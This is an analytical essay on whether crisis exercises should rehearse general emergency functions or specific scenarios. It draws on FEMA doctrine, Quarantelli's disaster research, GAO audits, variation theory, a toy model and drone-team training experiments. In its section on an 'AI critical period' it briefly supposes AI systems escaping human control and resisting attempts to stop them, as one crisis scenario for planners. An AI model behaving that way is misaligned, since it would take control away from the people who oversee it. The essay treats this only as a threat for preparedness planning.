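# General or scenario-specific crisis exercises when the form of the threat is unknown

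## Exercises, scenarios and the two approaches

In a crisis exercise, officials, emergency crews or company staff rehearse their response to an invented emergency, such as a flood, epidemic or cyberattack. They talk it through around a table or send out real vehicles, so that they can find the faults in their plans while mistakes do little harm. Exercises take staff away from other work, and most cities and ministries have time for only a few. Planners also do not know which emergency will come next. A city that uses its one large exercise of the year to prepare for a hurricane may face a chemical fire instead, and only some of what its staff practised will help. Planners disagree about how much of the practice is useful in a different emergency, and about what staff should rehearse to make more of it useful.

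Under the *all-hazards approach*, planners prepare for tasks common to most emergencies, whatever their cause, such as alerting people, taking command, passing on information and finding shelter. A *scenario-specific exercise* follows one detailed event and trains participants to respond to that kind of event. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held one, called Silent Echo, days before the 2026 hurricane season. CBS News (2026) reported in *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* that staff from FEMA, the Red Cross, the National Guard and the Coast Guard gathered in a coordination centre and followed an imaginary Category 2 hurricane towards Creole, Louisiana.

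One reason for some generality is that no person or organisation can consider every threat to a community, as Borell (2014) points out in *Manage everything or anything*, and preparing separately for each threat on even a partial list would be unworkable. But he grants that managing a particular emergency well takes a good understanding of what is peculiar to it. Planners therefore have to trade generality against specificity.

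### One chemical release, rehearsed two ways

Suppose a chlorine tank ruptures at a plant on the edge of a city. If the city follows the all-hazards approach, its staff would have practised reaching the police, the fire service and the hospitals at three in the morning, settling who commands, issuing one consistent warning and opening shelters. Any plausible emergency could have served as the scenario, and they would not have rehearsed a chlorine leak in particular. A city that had held a scenario-specific exercise would have practised most of the same tasks, but with a gas cloud, a wind direction and a particular plant. The right-hand column below follows the advice on hazardous materials in FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996).

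| Function | Practice for any emergency | What a toxic release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One commander whom every agency recognises | Chemists and toxicologists join the team; crews try to identify the substance before they go in, approach from upwind and wear protective gear |
| Public information | Fast, consistent messages | Health effects of the substance; how to take shelter indoors |
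| Evacuation | Routes, buses, help for hospital patients and prisoners | People move crosswind at first, or stay indoors |
| Mass care | Beds and food | Shelters upwind or out of range |
| Medical care | Triage and hospital capacity | Hospitals that can decontaminate patients |
| Resources | Lists of equipment and contacts | Stocks of protective gear and gas detectors |

FEMA told planners that evacuating people from a chemical release differs little from any other evacuation. It said the most important difference is that people should first move crosswind. A city with good general practice therefore has nearly everything it needs, but staff who don't know that detail could send buses along the path of the gas. Sometimes evacuation is the wrong response, because the cloud will pass before people can get out, and they are safer indoors with the windows closed and the ventilation off.

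### Two kinds of demand

Disaster researchers call the tasks that arise from the particular cause *hazard-generated demands*, such as pumping out floodwater or washing a toxic chemical off people. (The literature usually says "agent-generated", where the agent is the flood or the toxin.) They call the tasks that arise from responding *response-generated demands*, such as keeping dozens of organisations in contact or deciding which of them is in charge. An earthquake and a cyberattack on a bank have little in common as events, but both create these response-generated demands. The disaster sociologist E. L. Quarantelli based much of his case for general planning on this similarity.

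FEMA argued a little differently in 1996, starting from the premise, in its guide's chapter on the format of plans, that the causes of emergencies vary greatly but their potential effects do not. Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes can all drive people from their homes, so a city can write one plan for shelter and food and adjust it slightly for each. In the researchers' terms, sheltering displaced people is a hazard-generated demand that happens to recur across hazards.

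General rehearsal can therefore help either because hazards may have similar effects or because responders may face the same organising tasks whatever the hazard. One reason can hold without the other. If an attack freezes a country's payment systems, a well-practised shelter plan is no use because nobody needs shelter, but the agencies involved still have to find one another and agree on who decides. Planners cannot know beforehand whether an unprecedented threat will have effects like those of a flood, so rehearsing the organising tasks is the safer choice.

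### Types of exercise and what they are for

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides exercises into seven types, four based on discussion and three on operations. In a *seminar*, staff learn about a plan or a set of legal powers. In a *workshop*, the relevant people produce something together, such as a new procedure or an agreement between neighbouring cities to lend each other crews. In a *tabletop exercise*, officials talk through their decisions in a simulated emergency, while a facilitator keeps them focused on the problems the organisers want solved. In a *game*, two or more teams, often in competition, make moves under rules and deal with the results.

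An exercise is operations-based when participants act. A *drill* practises a single function in a single organisation, for example evacuating a building. In a *functional exercise*, managers run their command centre in real time while the organisers simulate the movement of crews and equipment. A *full-scale exercise* also deploys the crews, often from many agencies, and costs the most.

In all but the simplest exercises, organisers use *injects*, new information given to participants during the exercise to change the situation. An inject may be a phone call from someone playing the mayor, a news clip, or a note that the radios have failed. In larger exercises, controllers work from a master list of events to keep the play within the bounds they have set. These events and the responses the organisers expect make up the *script*. Afterwards the organisers write an *after-action report* on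 what the exercise showed and what the participants should correct. In its *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), the UK Cabinet Office tells planners who come away without any lessons to ask whether they designed the right exercise.

Exercises serve several purposes, and an exercise that suits one may be nearly worthless for another. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, list planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. A training exercise should give people practice at rare tasks, and its designers may simplify the story so that participants remember the main points. An exercise that tests a plan must be realistic enough to show the plan's gaps. Evaluation needs still more realism, because it is meant to estimate how well the organisation would do in a real event. A tabletop exercise can expose a missing legal power but not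 late ambulances, since no ambulance moves. If the organisers announce by inject that the radios have failed, they can watch how the team copes, but they learn nothing about how often the radios fail. Organisers who deliberately overwhelm a response system find out what breaks first, but the same part might not break in a smaller emergency.

All seven types except perhaps the seminar need a scenario of some sort, so the line between the two approaches is blurred. Even a general exercise has a flood or a fire in it. In a scenario-specific exercise, the organisers want people to learn the details of the event, whereas in a general one another event would have done as well. The Cabinet Office puts purpose and objectives before the scenario, and its own worked example mixes the approaches. It uses an environmental catastrophe, at the level that the UK's risk assessment treats as the reasonable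 worst case, and sets four objectives. One concerns the likely impacts of such an accident. The others would fit almost any crisis: running the national crisis cell at full capacity for 48 hours, giving staff practice in working across agencies, and finding lessons for the response system as a whole.

The diagnosis of what went wrong in an exercise can also be general or specific. Jackson and McKay imagine a chemical weapons exercise in which the hazardous materials response goes badly. If the trouble began in communications or command, planners could fix it through a quite different scenario rather than the more obvious choice of another hazardous materials exercise, and their staff would also see a new kind of incident.

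### US doctrine since 1996

American federal guidance has favoured each approach in turn. The government issued a civil defence guide in the 1960s and another in the 1970s. According to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, the 1996 guide drew on the lessons of Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Midwest floods of 1993. In it, FEMA asked states and cities to organise their plans around functions and named eight core ones: directing the operation, communication between agencies, warning the public, keeping the public informed as events unfold, evacuation, shelter and food for the displaced (which the guide calls mass care), medical treatment, and the supply of staff and equipment.

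FEMA did not prescribe the list of functions, and suggested search and rescue or damage assessment as possible additions. A short basic plan would sit above the functional plans, and appendices below them would cover the needs created by a particular hazard wherever the general text did not tell staff enough to do the job. FEMA allowed a separate plan for each hazard but advised against it, partly because the functional plans had to let a city "cope with any unforeseen emergency".

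In April 2001 FEMA added an attachment on terrorism to the guide. After the attacks of September 11 the attachment became a separate planning guide, *Managing the Emergency Consequences of Terrorist Incidents* (2002). In December 2003 President Bush ordered a national preparedness goal for all hazards, and the White House's Homeland Security Council drew up fifteen planning scenarios for it. Bea (2005) lists them in *The National Preparedness System*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Twelve are terrorist attacks, including a ten-kiloton nuclear explosion, anthrax sprayed over a city, nerve gas in office buildings, a cyberattack on the financial system and a chlorine release caused by explosives. In the chlorine scenario, 17,500 people die, 100,000 are hospitalized and up to 70,000 are evacuated. The other three scenarios are an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a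 Category 5 hurricane.

Officials meant the fifteen scenarios to bring out the full range of needs that such events might create, not to serve as forecasts. They justified the emphasis on weapons of mass destruction by saying that such attacks posed the gravest threat and were the ones the country was least prepared for. Federal funding reinforced this emphasis. Congress had provided roughly $3.6 billion for state and local preparedness in 2005, and that year's grant rules required the scenarios in exercises under certain federal programmes to be "terrorism-related". Bea recorded the complaint that this displaced the all-hazards approach and neglected natural disasters, which are far more frequent. He also recorded the opposite worry, that officials who considered the scenarios only from an all-hazards perspective might miss dangers specific to a terrorist attack, such as a second team of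 attackers waiting for the rescuers.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then derived general lists of tasks and capabilities from the scenarios. A *capability* means the people, equipment, authority and practice that an organisation needs to carry out a function to a stated standard. By the time DHS (2007) published its final guidelines in September 2007, the lists contained about 1,600 tasks and 37 capabilities for communities and all levels of government to cover between them. The department intended the capabilities for any catastrophe, including ones outside the fifteen scenarios. Many, such as evacuation or running an operations centre, would have fitted in the 1996 guide. Others, such as disposing of explosive devices, plainly came from the terrorist scenarios, and because most of the scenarios were attacks, the list may be less general than the department intended. The government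 later replaced the 37 with a new set of "core capabilities". The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities*, a table that appears to be official, assigns each old capability to a single new one, though a few of the matches are strained.

FEMA's 2021 planning guide, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans*, still describes a base plan with annexes. But in March 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025) directed his national security adviser to review preparedness policy so as to "move away from an all-hazards approach". For critical infrastructure, the order calls for a "risk-informed approach" instead, without defining it. It also calls for a national register that quantifies risks. When the White House released a resilience strategy in 2026, it again promised a "risk-informed posture". Ranking risks by number is a sensible way to divide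 a budget among floods and wildfires, which have long records, but it helps much less with a hazard that has never occurred.

### The AI critical period

The *AI critical period* is the time just before and during the arrival of AI able to transform society, when governments and companies must make large decisions quickly. A crisis in that period could take several forms. In a *loss of control*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In a case of misuse, a person or group uses a capable system to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Thieves might copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone with enough computing power run it. Two states might resort to threats or sabotage because each fears that the other will develop transformative AI first. The crisis could also be economic, with firms replacing workers or markets falling faster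 than governments can react.

Each form of the threat creates different hazard-generated demands and puts different people in charge. Engineers who can shut down a data centre matter a great deal in a loss of control but hardly at all in a wave of layoffs, where a finance ministry would lead.

Planners cannot say which form a crisis will take, and more study would probably not settle it. To estimate the risk of a chemical release, FEMA told them to use records of past releases, road and rail accident statistics, engineering studies of how plants fail, and professional opinion. For the AI critical period there are no past cases to count, and engineering studies would have to describe systems that nobody has built. That leaves opinion, and experts disagree widely even on the date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median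 expert estimate of 2050 for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it arrives this century. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will have built its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, but they are hard to reconcile. The date also affects the form, since a crisis in 2028 would arise amid today's laws, companies and rivalries, and one in 2050 amid institutions that nobody can now describe. A crisis may change form as it goes on, too. A government that discovers the theft of a model may threaten the state that it blames, and officials who had rehearsed only the theft would then have to handle a confrontation.

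## The arguments for general and for specific rehearsal

### Quarantelli's argument

Quarantelli was the founding director of the Disaster Research Center, an American university institute that has studied disasters in the field since 1963. His *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994) summarises his case for the general approach, which he called "generic" planning. He argued that responders face the same organising tasks in disasters with different causes, and that most responses go wrong in those tasks. A city that plans for each hazard separately also repeats much of the work. He concluded that a city should put most of its effort into the tasks that recur and add special provisions for the rest.

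The claim that different disasters create common tasks goes back to *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972), which lists demands created by the hazard and demands created by the response. The hazard-generated demands are warning, preparations before impact, search and rescue, care of the injured and dead, food and shelter, restoring services such as electricity, protection against further dangers, and public order. The response-generated demands are communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and control and authority. A tornado and a slow flood call for very different amounts of search and rescue, but many organisations respond to any disaster, and someone has to coordinate them. When a large fire broke out near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, researchers counted nearly 350 organisations on the site,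 including 31 fire departments and at least 52 participants from the private sector. Those organisations would have had much the same trouble finding out who was doing what after an earthquake.

Quarantelli thought people's behaviour also recurred from one disaster to another. He wrote that the same things make people believe a warning about a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. After any mass-casualty event, the less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, and ambulances overload some hospitals while others stand half empty.

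Quarantelli supported his claim that responses fail mostly in the organising tasks by contrasting victims with organisations. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993) he reported that panic is very rare and that survivors themselves typically carry out over 90 per cent of the rescues. Organisations, by contrast, are slow to mobilise, mainly because they can't find out what has happened, and nobody knows whose job it is to list the missing. This only partly supports his conclusion, because an organisation can also fail through ignorance of the hazard. Quarantelli himself gives the example of fire crews, who normally race to a fire and attack it, and who can turn a minor chemical accident into a major one by doing the same there. Better communication between agencies would not have helped those crews unless somebody they were talking to knew enough about chemicals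 to tell them to wait.

The simplest argument for a general approach is that it avoids duplication. Quarantelli found that many places had separate groups planning for chemical accidents, nuclear plants and floods, often with little contact between them. A city organised this way pays several times for similar work, and its plans may conflict or leave gaps in a real event. A single programme also wins broader political support, since everyone with an interest in any hazard has a reason to back it. The argument is strong for plans and offices but weaker for exercises, because a city can keep one plan and one emergency office and still rehearse a chlorine leak in detail.

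These conclusions rest on extensive fieldwork. By 1972 the center had studied more than 100 community disasters in seven years, and by 1993 Quarantelli could cite over 535 of its field studies since 1963, along with other researchers' work in about three dozen countries. The studies show convincingly that similar organisational problems recur. They are weaker evidence that general preparation solves them, because a researcher who arrives after a flood can't see how the same city would have done with a different kind of plan. Quarantelli also reported only a partial correlation between planning and managing a disaster well. He attributed this partly to bad planning, including planning for single hazards, and partly to officials who expected a plan to run the response for them.

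Planners who accept his argument still have to decide which general skills to practise. American guidance has long ranked direction by a recognised commander among the most important. Quarantelli thought this model, borrowed from a stereotype of military life, seldom works in disasters, where dozens of organisations must act at once under their own authority. He wanted planners to aim for coordination and worry less about who is in charge. If he was right, a city could train its staff thoroughly in a general skill that fits few real events.

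### What the GAO comparison measured

*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared what responders need for terrorist attacks with what they need for natural and accidental disasters. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then listed 36 target capabilities (37 in the final version). GAO's auditors read the department's description of each and found that 30 applied to all hazards and six were specific to terrorism. Five of the six concerned prevention, such as detecting weapons, investigating suspects and analysing intelligence, and the sixth was protecting critical infrastructure against attack. All 21 response capabilities and all three recovery capabilities applied to every type of event. DHS officials agreed with this classification. Their own analysis of the fifteen planning scenarios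 had found that responders would have to perform about 80 per cent of the tasks whatever the scenario.

One expert told GAO's auditors that the response at the Pentagon on September 11 combined five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. This is good evidence against building a separate system for terrorism, and GAO's interviews support the same conclusion. Of 54 police, fire and other responder departments that answered the question, 37 said that responding to terrorism was more similar than different, or very similar, to responding to other disasters. The auditors did not choose the departments at random, so the figure only describes those they spoke to.

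GAO's count is a less direct test of Quarantelli's premise than it looks, though, because GAO classed a capability as "all hazards" if it was useful beyond terrorism, even if it wasn't useful in every disaster. The 30 include isolation and quarantine, which has little to do with an earthquake. They also include the response to weapons of mass destruction, because DHS had merged it with the response to ordinary hazardous materials. Judged by the 1972 lists, only about six of the 30 are response-generated, including communications, running an operations centre, managing the incident on site and handling volunteers. Most of the others are jobs that several hazards happen to require, such as firefighting, sheltering and distributing medicines. GAO's count therefore supports FEMA's argument, that different causes have similar effects, more than it supports Quarantelli's.

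The count also doesn't measure how well a skill carries over from one event to another. Two events may both require mass distribution of medicines but differ in speed, in the fear they cause, and in whether staff dare to come to work. GAO itself warned that a terrorist attack might require more of the capabilities at once, or more people to supply them. A team that can do each task separately may still fail when it must do them all together.

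All six exceptions arise because attacks are deliberate. Police can stop a bomber but not a hurricane, so only terrorism calls for detection, intelligence and investigation. An opponent can also adapt. Officials from several departments told GAO that they now approach any scene alert to a second device or attack aimed at rescuers. Among the possible crises of an AI critical period, misuse, the theft of model weights and a confrontation between states all involve a human opponent. Loss of control might also involve an opponent, if the AI systems worked against attempts to stop them. The capabilities that GAO found to be common would probably help in such crises, but staff who had practised only those would lack practice in dealing with an opponent.

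### The case for specifics

People who favour specific rehearsal usually begin with tasks that nobody can improvise. Neighbours can dig each other out of rubble, as Quarantelli noted, but they can't operate on the injured or test the water for contamination. He found that most of the people and materials a response needs are already near the site, except for very specialised equipment. His example of a special provision within a general plan is decontaminating an area after a release of radiation, which staff must know how to do before the event. Twelve of the departments that GAO interviewed named radiological and biological attacks among the events for which they felt least prepared, and these are the cases where good command and friendly relations with the next county help least.

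The generalist can answer that the plan has annexes for this, and that Quarantelli never proposed to do without them. That answer works for hazards somebody has listed, but a new threat has no annex. General preparation can then offer only a staff who quickly find the people who understand the threat, and even that takes time. Quarantelli did not think the delay mattered much, because he held that an appropriate response is more important than a fast one and that officials should first get valid information. This is sensible advice for an earthquake, where most of the damage is done before officials start asking questions. It is riskier in a disaster that grows while they ask, such as an epidemic in its early weeks.

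Another objection is that technological disasters differ from natural ones and need their own plans. Kim (1995), in *Disaster Planning*, reviewed both sides and found the objection common among researchers who study chronic or long-term effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why. It killed and injured nobody and would hardly count as a disaster by casualties or destroyed buildings, but it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and higher construction costs. Kim nevertheless sided with generic planning. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), a paper from the Disaster Research Center, challenged the distinction between natural and man-made disasters, arguing that planners should look at how a disaster affects a society rather than at its physical features.

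This disagreement is partly about time. Quarantelli's evidence comes mostly from the days around impact, while his opponents studied communities living for years with contamination or the fear of it, so both could be right. He also agreed that disasters differ in ways that matter to planners, including predictability, controllability, speed of onset, warning time, duration and reach. He denied only that these differences correspond to the type of hazard. Most earthquakes and explosions allow no warning, so they belong in the same category for evacuation planning. Two chemical accidents may have almost nothing in common if one substance explodes and the other slowly poisons a river.

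His evidence is also limited by the kind of crisis it covers. Disaster researchers separate *consensus* crises, such as floods and industrial accidents, in which nearly everyone wants the trouble to end as soon as possible, from *conflict* crises, such as riots, in which some participants want it to continue. Nearly all the center's generalisations about helpful citizens and volunteers converging on the scene come from consensus crises. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) published after Hurricane Katrina, Quarantelli reported that scholars disagreed about whether terrorist attacks belong in the same category. His findings about trust and cooperation may not apply to an event in which one side lies to the responders or tries to stop them.

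General exercises can also be too vague to reveal a plan's faults. In a tabletop exercise where "a major incident" requires evacuation, the transport chief can satisfy everyone by saying that the buses will go out. If the incident is a chlorine leak at the plant beside the bus depot, with the wind blowing towards the depot, the chief has to admit that the drivers can't reach their vehicles. A plan's gaps usually lie in this kind of detail. Generalists can rightly reply that a city can use a detailed scenario for a general purpose, but the designers' choice of details then determines which gaps come to light. Running many detailed scenarios would reveal more gaps, though a UK official has objected that this would cost too much.

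### Catastrophes

The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the case for general preparation comes from Quarantelli himself. He insisted that a disaster is not just a very large traffic accident, because it forces organisations to work with strangers, give up some of their independence and apply different standards. In the SSRC essay he argued that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters, just as disasters differ from everyday emergencies, and he named six differences. A catastrophe damages most of a community's buildings, including the bases of its emergency services. Local officials cannot do their usual jobs, sometimes because they are dead or injured. Nearby towns cannot help because the event has hit them too. Most everyday functions stop at once. National news media cover the event for longer and check their stories less. The highest levels of national government become directly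 involved.

Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so people there could not stay with relatives or friends nearby, as disaster victims normally do. Victims of the 1985 Mexico City earthquake did so, because the city lost less than 2 per cent of its housing even though the disaster was a major one. So even shelter, a function on every general list, becomes a different task when the scale of the damage changes.

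The organising tasks change as well. In an ordinary disaster the coordinator's problem is usually too many helpers. In a catastrophe the local coordinator may have no office, no telephone and no neighbours to call, and outsiders who don't know the place take over. Quarantelli's claim that response-generated demands recur therefore holds better across causes than across scales. A city might rehearse command and communication every year with a flood, then a fire, then a gas leak, varying the cause, which matters less by his account, but never practise at a scale where it loses its own headquarters.

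He still saw some use for general preparation in a catastrophe. Individuals behave much as they do in disasters, and he thought that planning from the ground up would be even better for catastrophes. He wrote that plans should probably still stay close to everyday ways of working. But he also said that a catastrophe demands far more innovation than a disaster, and staff who stay close to familiar practice get little experience of abandoning it. An AI crisis could have several features of a catastrophe without destroying any buildings. If the same model ran hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries and had to be switched off, everyday functions would stop at the same time and neighbours would be unable to help.

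### Plans as fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke's criticism applies to both approaches. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he studied plans for large oil spills, evacuation around a nuclear power station and civil defence in a nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Organisations write such plans for events of which they have almost no useful experience. The planners claim that the unknown event resembles one they do know, for example that fleeing a reactor accident is much like fleeing a storm. The plan then serves mainly to persuade regulators and the public that experts have the danger under control, and it can do this however badly it would work in a real emergency.

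A detailed script for an unprecedented event is easy to criticize because no evidence supports its precision. But the general approach depends even more heavily on claims that emergencies resemble one another. When planners say that evacuation is largely the same task in every emergency, they are either reporting a finding from field studies or asserting a resemblance without evidence, as Clarke described, and the plan's wording will not show which. Planners can check such claims against plenty of experience with hurricanes and chemical spills. Nobody has experience with an AI system outside human control, so an official who says that existing crisis arrangements can handle one is reasoning by analogy.

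Quarantelli shared part of this suspicion. He warned that communities think they are prepared because they have a written plan, and that after-action reports too often defend what the agency did. He recommended treating planning as a continuing process of meetings, drills and agreements, with the document as one small product. Clarke's argument suggests that drills can become part of the fantasy too. If the same office writes the scenario, chooses the injects and grades the result, the exercise may only act out the plan. It becomes a test when participants can fail and someone outside the office learns of the failure.

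### Learning the general through the specific

The Swedish researchers Borell and Eriksson (2013) reject the assumption, shared by the arguments so far, that time spent on particulars is time lost to general skill. Their paper, *Learning effectiveness of discussion-based crisis management exercises*, starts from the complaint that exercises sometimes produce weak or vague learning that is of little use elsewhere. They explain this with *variation theory*, from education research. According to this theory, people can act well in a situation only if they notice the features that matter in it, and they learn to notice a feature by seeing it change. For example, someone who had only ever seen green objects would have no reason to notice colour.

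For example, a team that rehearses a chlorine leak five times with the same south wind learns one route out of the city. If the facilitator changes the wind direction halfway through, the team learns that the route depends on the wind. If the facilitator says the cloud will pass in ten minutes instead of two hours, the team learns that whether to evacuate at all depends on how long the danger lasts. Contrasts between scenarios, rather than within one, teach other things. If the next exercise is a payment system failure, the wind no longer matters, but participants again have to ask how long the danger will last and who can stop it at its source. They also see what stays the same, such as the need to agree on one public message.

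Borell and Eriksson suggest that designers write a scenario as a set of parameters and center the exercise on changing them. The designers pick aspects of reality that will probably matter in future crises and build them into the scenario. Participants discuss the scenario, change the parameters and discuss it again. Each participant should come away with the habit of looking for those parameters in a real event. Perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's usual ways of coordinating, is similar in one respect, since it also breaks up a single fixed way of doing the job.

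In his later paper, Borell used ordinary word meanings to explain how people generalise from particular cases. A person can move up from "apple" to "fruit" and back down to "pear". In the same way, a planner can move up from "chlorine cloud" to "danger that spreads through the air" and back down to wildfire smoke or a virus. Each step up loses detail but makes comparison possible. In Borell's view, FEMA's list of eight core functions came from this kind of generalisation. He concluded that the generic is pointless without a foundation in specifics. A participant who has practised "communication" only in the abstract has no specific cases to generalise from.

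An exercise programme can therefore be full of detail and still aim at general skill, provided that the details vary, whereas a programme that repeats one detailed scenario trains for that scenario. Designers could vary the features in Quarantelli's list of ways in which disasters differ, such as warning time, speed of onset, duration, scope and controllability. They could also add the presence of an opponent and the loss of the responders' own headquarters.

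A weakness of the theory is that designers must first choose which aspects will probably be important. If they choose badly, the team becomes skilled at noticing things that turn out not to matter. Nobody can be sure of choosing well for an unprecedented threat, although abstract parameters such as warning time are a safer choice than concrete ones such as the toxicity of a gas. Borell and Eriksson's argument is theoretical and does not by itself establish how much better a varied programme works than a repetitive one.

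### A toy model

A small calculation makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no study. A government has ten exercise days and faces five possible forms of crisis, for example loss of control, misuse, theft of model weights, a confrontation between states and an economic shock. It can spend days on any of the five or on general training. A day spent on the form that actually occurs counts in full. A day spent on a different form counts at a rate *t*, for transfer, and a day of general training counts at a rate *c* whatever happens. The payoff for a form is the square root of the total, because the first days of practice teach more than the later ones. Weighting each form by its probability *p* gives

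payoff = Σ pᵢ × √(xᵢ + t × days on other forms + c × g)

where *x* is the number of days spent on a form and *g* the number of general days. Let the five forms be equally likely, with *t* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.5.

| Use of the ten days | Average over the five listed forms | If a sixth, unlisted form occurs |
|---|---|---|
| All on one form | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Two on each form | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| All on general training | 2.24 | 2.24 |

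If the government spends two days on each form, it has two full days of training for whichever form occurs, and the other eight days count a quarter each. The total is equivalent to four full days, and the square root of four is 2. Ten days of general training count one half each, which is equivalent to five full days. General training beats the even split whenever *c* is larger than 1/K + (1 − 1/K)t, where K is the number of forms. Here that threshold is 0.4. It falls as the number of forms rises, because each form gets fewer days, and with twenty forms it is about 0.29.

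The result can reverse when one form is more likely than the others. If its probability is above about 0.41, ten days of training on that form beat ten days of general training. If the other four forms are equally likely, the best plan is all general training up to a probability of one third, a mix of general and specific training between one third and one half, and all specific training above one half. For a Gulf Coast town that devotes its main exercise to a hurricane, the probability of a hurricane is plausibly in the upper part of this range, and the town has weather records to support that estimate.

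The last column shows what happens if the crisis takes a form that nobody listed. Every day of specific training then counts only at the rate *t*, however the government spread those days. General training scores higher if *c* is larger than *t*, which is a much easier condition to meet. This assumes that general training helps as much with the unlisted form as with the listed ones. Quarantelli's work on catastrophes is a reason to doubt that. If *c* dropped to 0.2 for the unlisted form, the general plan would score 1.41, below the specific ones.

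Practice can also do harm, when people apply the rehearsed response to an event it doesn't fit. In the model *t* is then negative. To keep the square roots defined, suppose that ordinary work gives every team the equivalent of two days' practice, and let *t* be −0.1. A team that never exercises scores 1.41 on any form. A team that spends all ten days on one form scores only 1.00 if an unlisted form occurs, which is worse than not exercising. A team with general training scores 2.65.

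Under variation theory, contrasting scenarios raise *t* and repetition does not. In the original example, the even split does better than general training on the listed forms once *t* passes 0.375, and on an unlisted form once *t* passes 0.5. One can also describe a varied programme as general training done well, in which case it raises *c*, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two descriptions.

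The choice between general and specific rehearsal depends on the values of *c*, *t* and *p*. Quarantelli's field studies are a reason to think *c* is fairly high in ordinary disasters, because the organising tasks recur. GAO's 30 shared capabilities and the 80 per cent of shared tasks don't estimate *c* or *t*, because they count the tasks that events have in common, not the skill that people carry from one to the next. Supporters of specific rehearsal can argue that *c* is low for technical tasks, or that one threat is likely enough to deserve most of the rehearsal days. Nobody has a sound estimate of *p* for an AI critical period, but researchers can measure *c* and *t*, at least roughly, by training people on one kind of problem and testing them on another.

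## Experiments on training and evaluations of exercises

The US Department of Defense asked the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation, how to train forces for unforeseen threats. IDA concluded that unpredictability was the main feature of the situations these forces would face, and that adaptability was the skill they most needed. But the department had no agreed definition of adaptability, and there was no empirical evidence that training could improve it. The department then asked IDA to help design an experiment.

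### Drone crews and unexpected events

Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen, then at Arizona State University, ran the controlled test that comes closest to the question. For *Training adaptive teams* (2010), they assigned 26 teams to three kinds of training. Each three-member team operated a simulated drone from the ground and had to work together to photograph targets. The teams flew nine missions, three of which were tests with situations they had not met before. The researchers measured how well each team performed, how fast it responded to the new events and how much knowledge its members shared.

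In *procedural training*, the traditional method, a team learned one way of coordinating and kept to it. In *cross-training*, members learned one another's jobs, on the theory that people who know what a colleague needs will provide it without being asked. In *perturbation training*, trainers disrupted the team's usual ways of coordinating while it was still learning the task, so that members had to find other ways.

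Suppose a navigator normally tells the pilot how high to fly over a target, and the pilot tells the photographer when to shoot. A trainer could perturb this crew by cutting the line between navigator and pilot for a few minutes without suggesting a remedy. The crew might pass the altitude through the photographer, or the pilot might work it out from the last target. When the line is restored, they can return to their old habit, but they now know another way to get the same information. A perturbation forces people to reorganise, which simply making the mission harder does not. In a chlorine exercise, removing the hospital liaison officer for an hour would be a perturbation, but reporting a second leak would not, because everyone could organise the extra work as they always do.

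| Training | What the team practised | Result on the three test missions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | One fixed way of coordinating | Least adaptive teams |
| Cross-training | One another's jobs | Highest average in one test; significant gains in shared knowledge of teamwork |
| Perturbation | Coordinating when the usual links fail | Significantly better than the other teams in two tests |

The result supports the view that people who have rehearsed one script cope badly when events depart from it. But it doesn't settle the dispute between the all-hazards approach and scenario-specific exercises, because all 26 teams practised the same kind of mission and the new events happened within it. The teams differed in how they practised. One city could disrupt its annual hurricane exercise every twenty minutes, while another ran a "general" exercise in which the same people telephoned each other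 in the same order every year. Judging by this experiment, the hurricane exercise might well prepare staff better for a surprise.

The experiment was also small, with 26 teams split into three groups of eight or nine, so a few talented crews could shift a group's average. Perturbation training brought no significant advantage in one of the three tests. Every team received some training, because a crew that had never learned the task could hardly fly the missions. The results therefore rank the three methods but do not show whether procedural training left teams worse prepared for surprises than no training would have. In the toy model, this is the question of whether *t*, the rate at which practice on one form of crisis counts towards another, can be negative.

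In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) report how the teams performed when tested again eight to eleven weeks after training. The perturbation-trained teams performed significantly better under a high workload, and the rigidly trained teams did significantly worse in one of the later missions. It is encouraging that the difference remained after two months, because skills that people practise once tend to fade. However, two months is short for an agency that exercises once a year and replaces many of its staff between exercises.

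### Why disruption might help

Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, explain these results with a theory borrowed from physics and mathematics. Team members who keep interacting tend to settle into a regular pattern, called an *attractor*. A team with a very stable pattern quickly returns to it after a disturbance, but a disturbance can change the habits of a team that is still settling down. This is a reason to disrupt a team early, while it is learning. If the theory holds for larger organisations, the staff of a newly created AI crisis unit would gain more from disrupted exercises in the unit's first year than after a decade of routine.

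A team that is stable in this sense may vary what it does from minute to minute to keep the whole task on course, whereas a rigid team does the same thing every time. Gorman and his co-authors compare this variation with heart rate, which changes from beat to beat in a healthy body.

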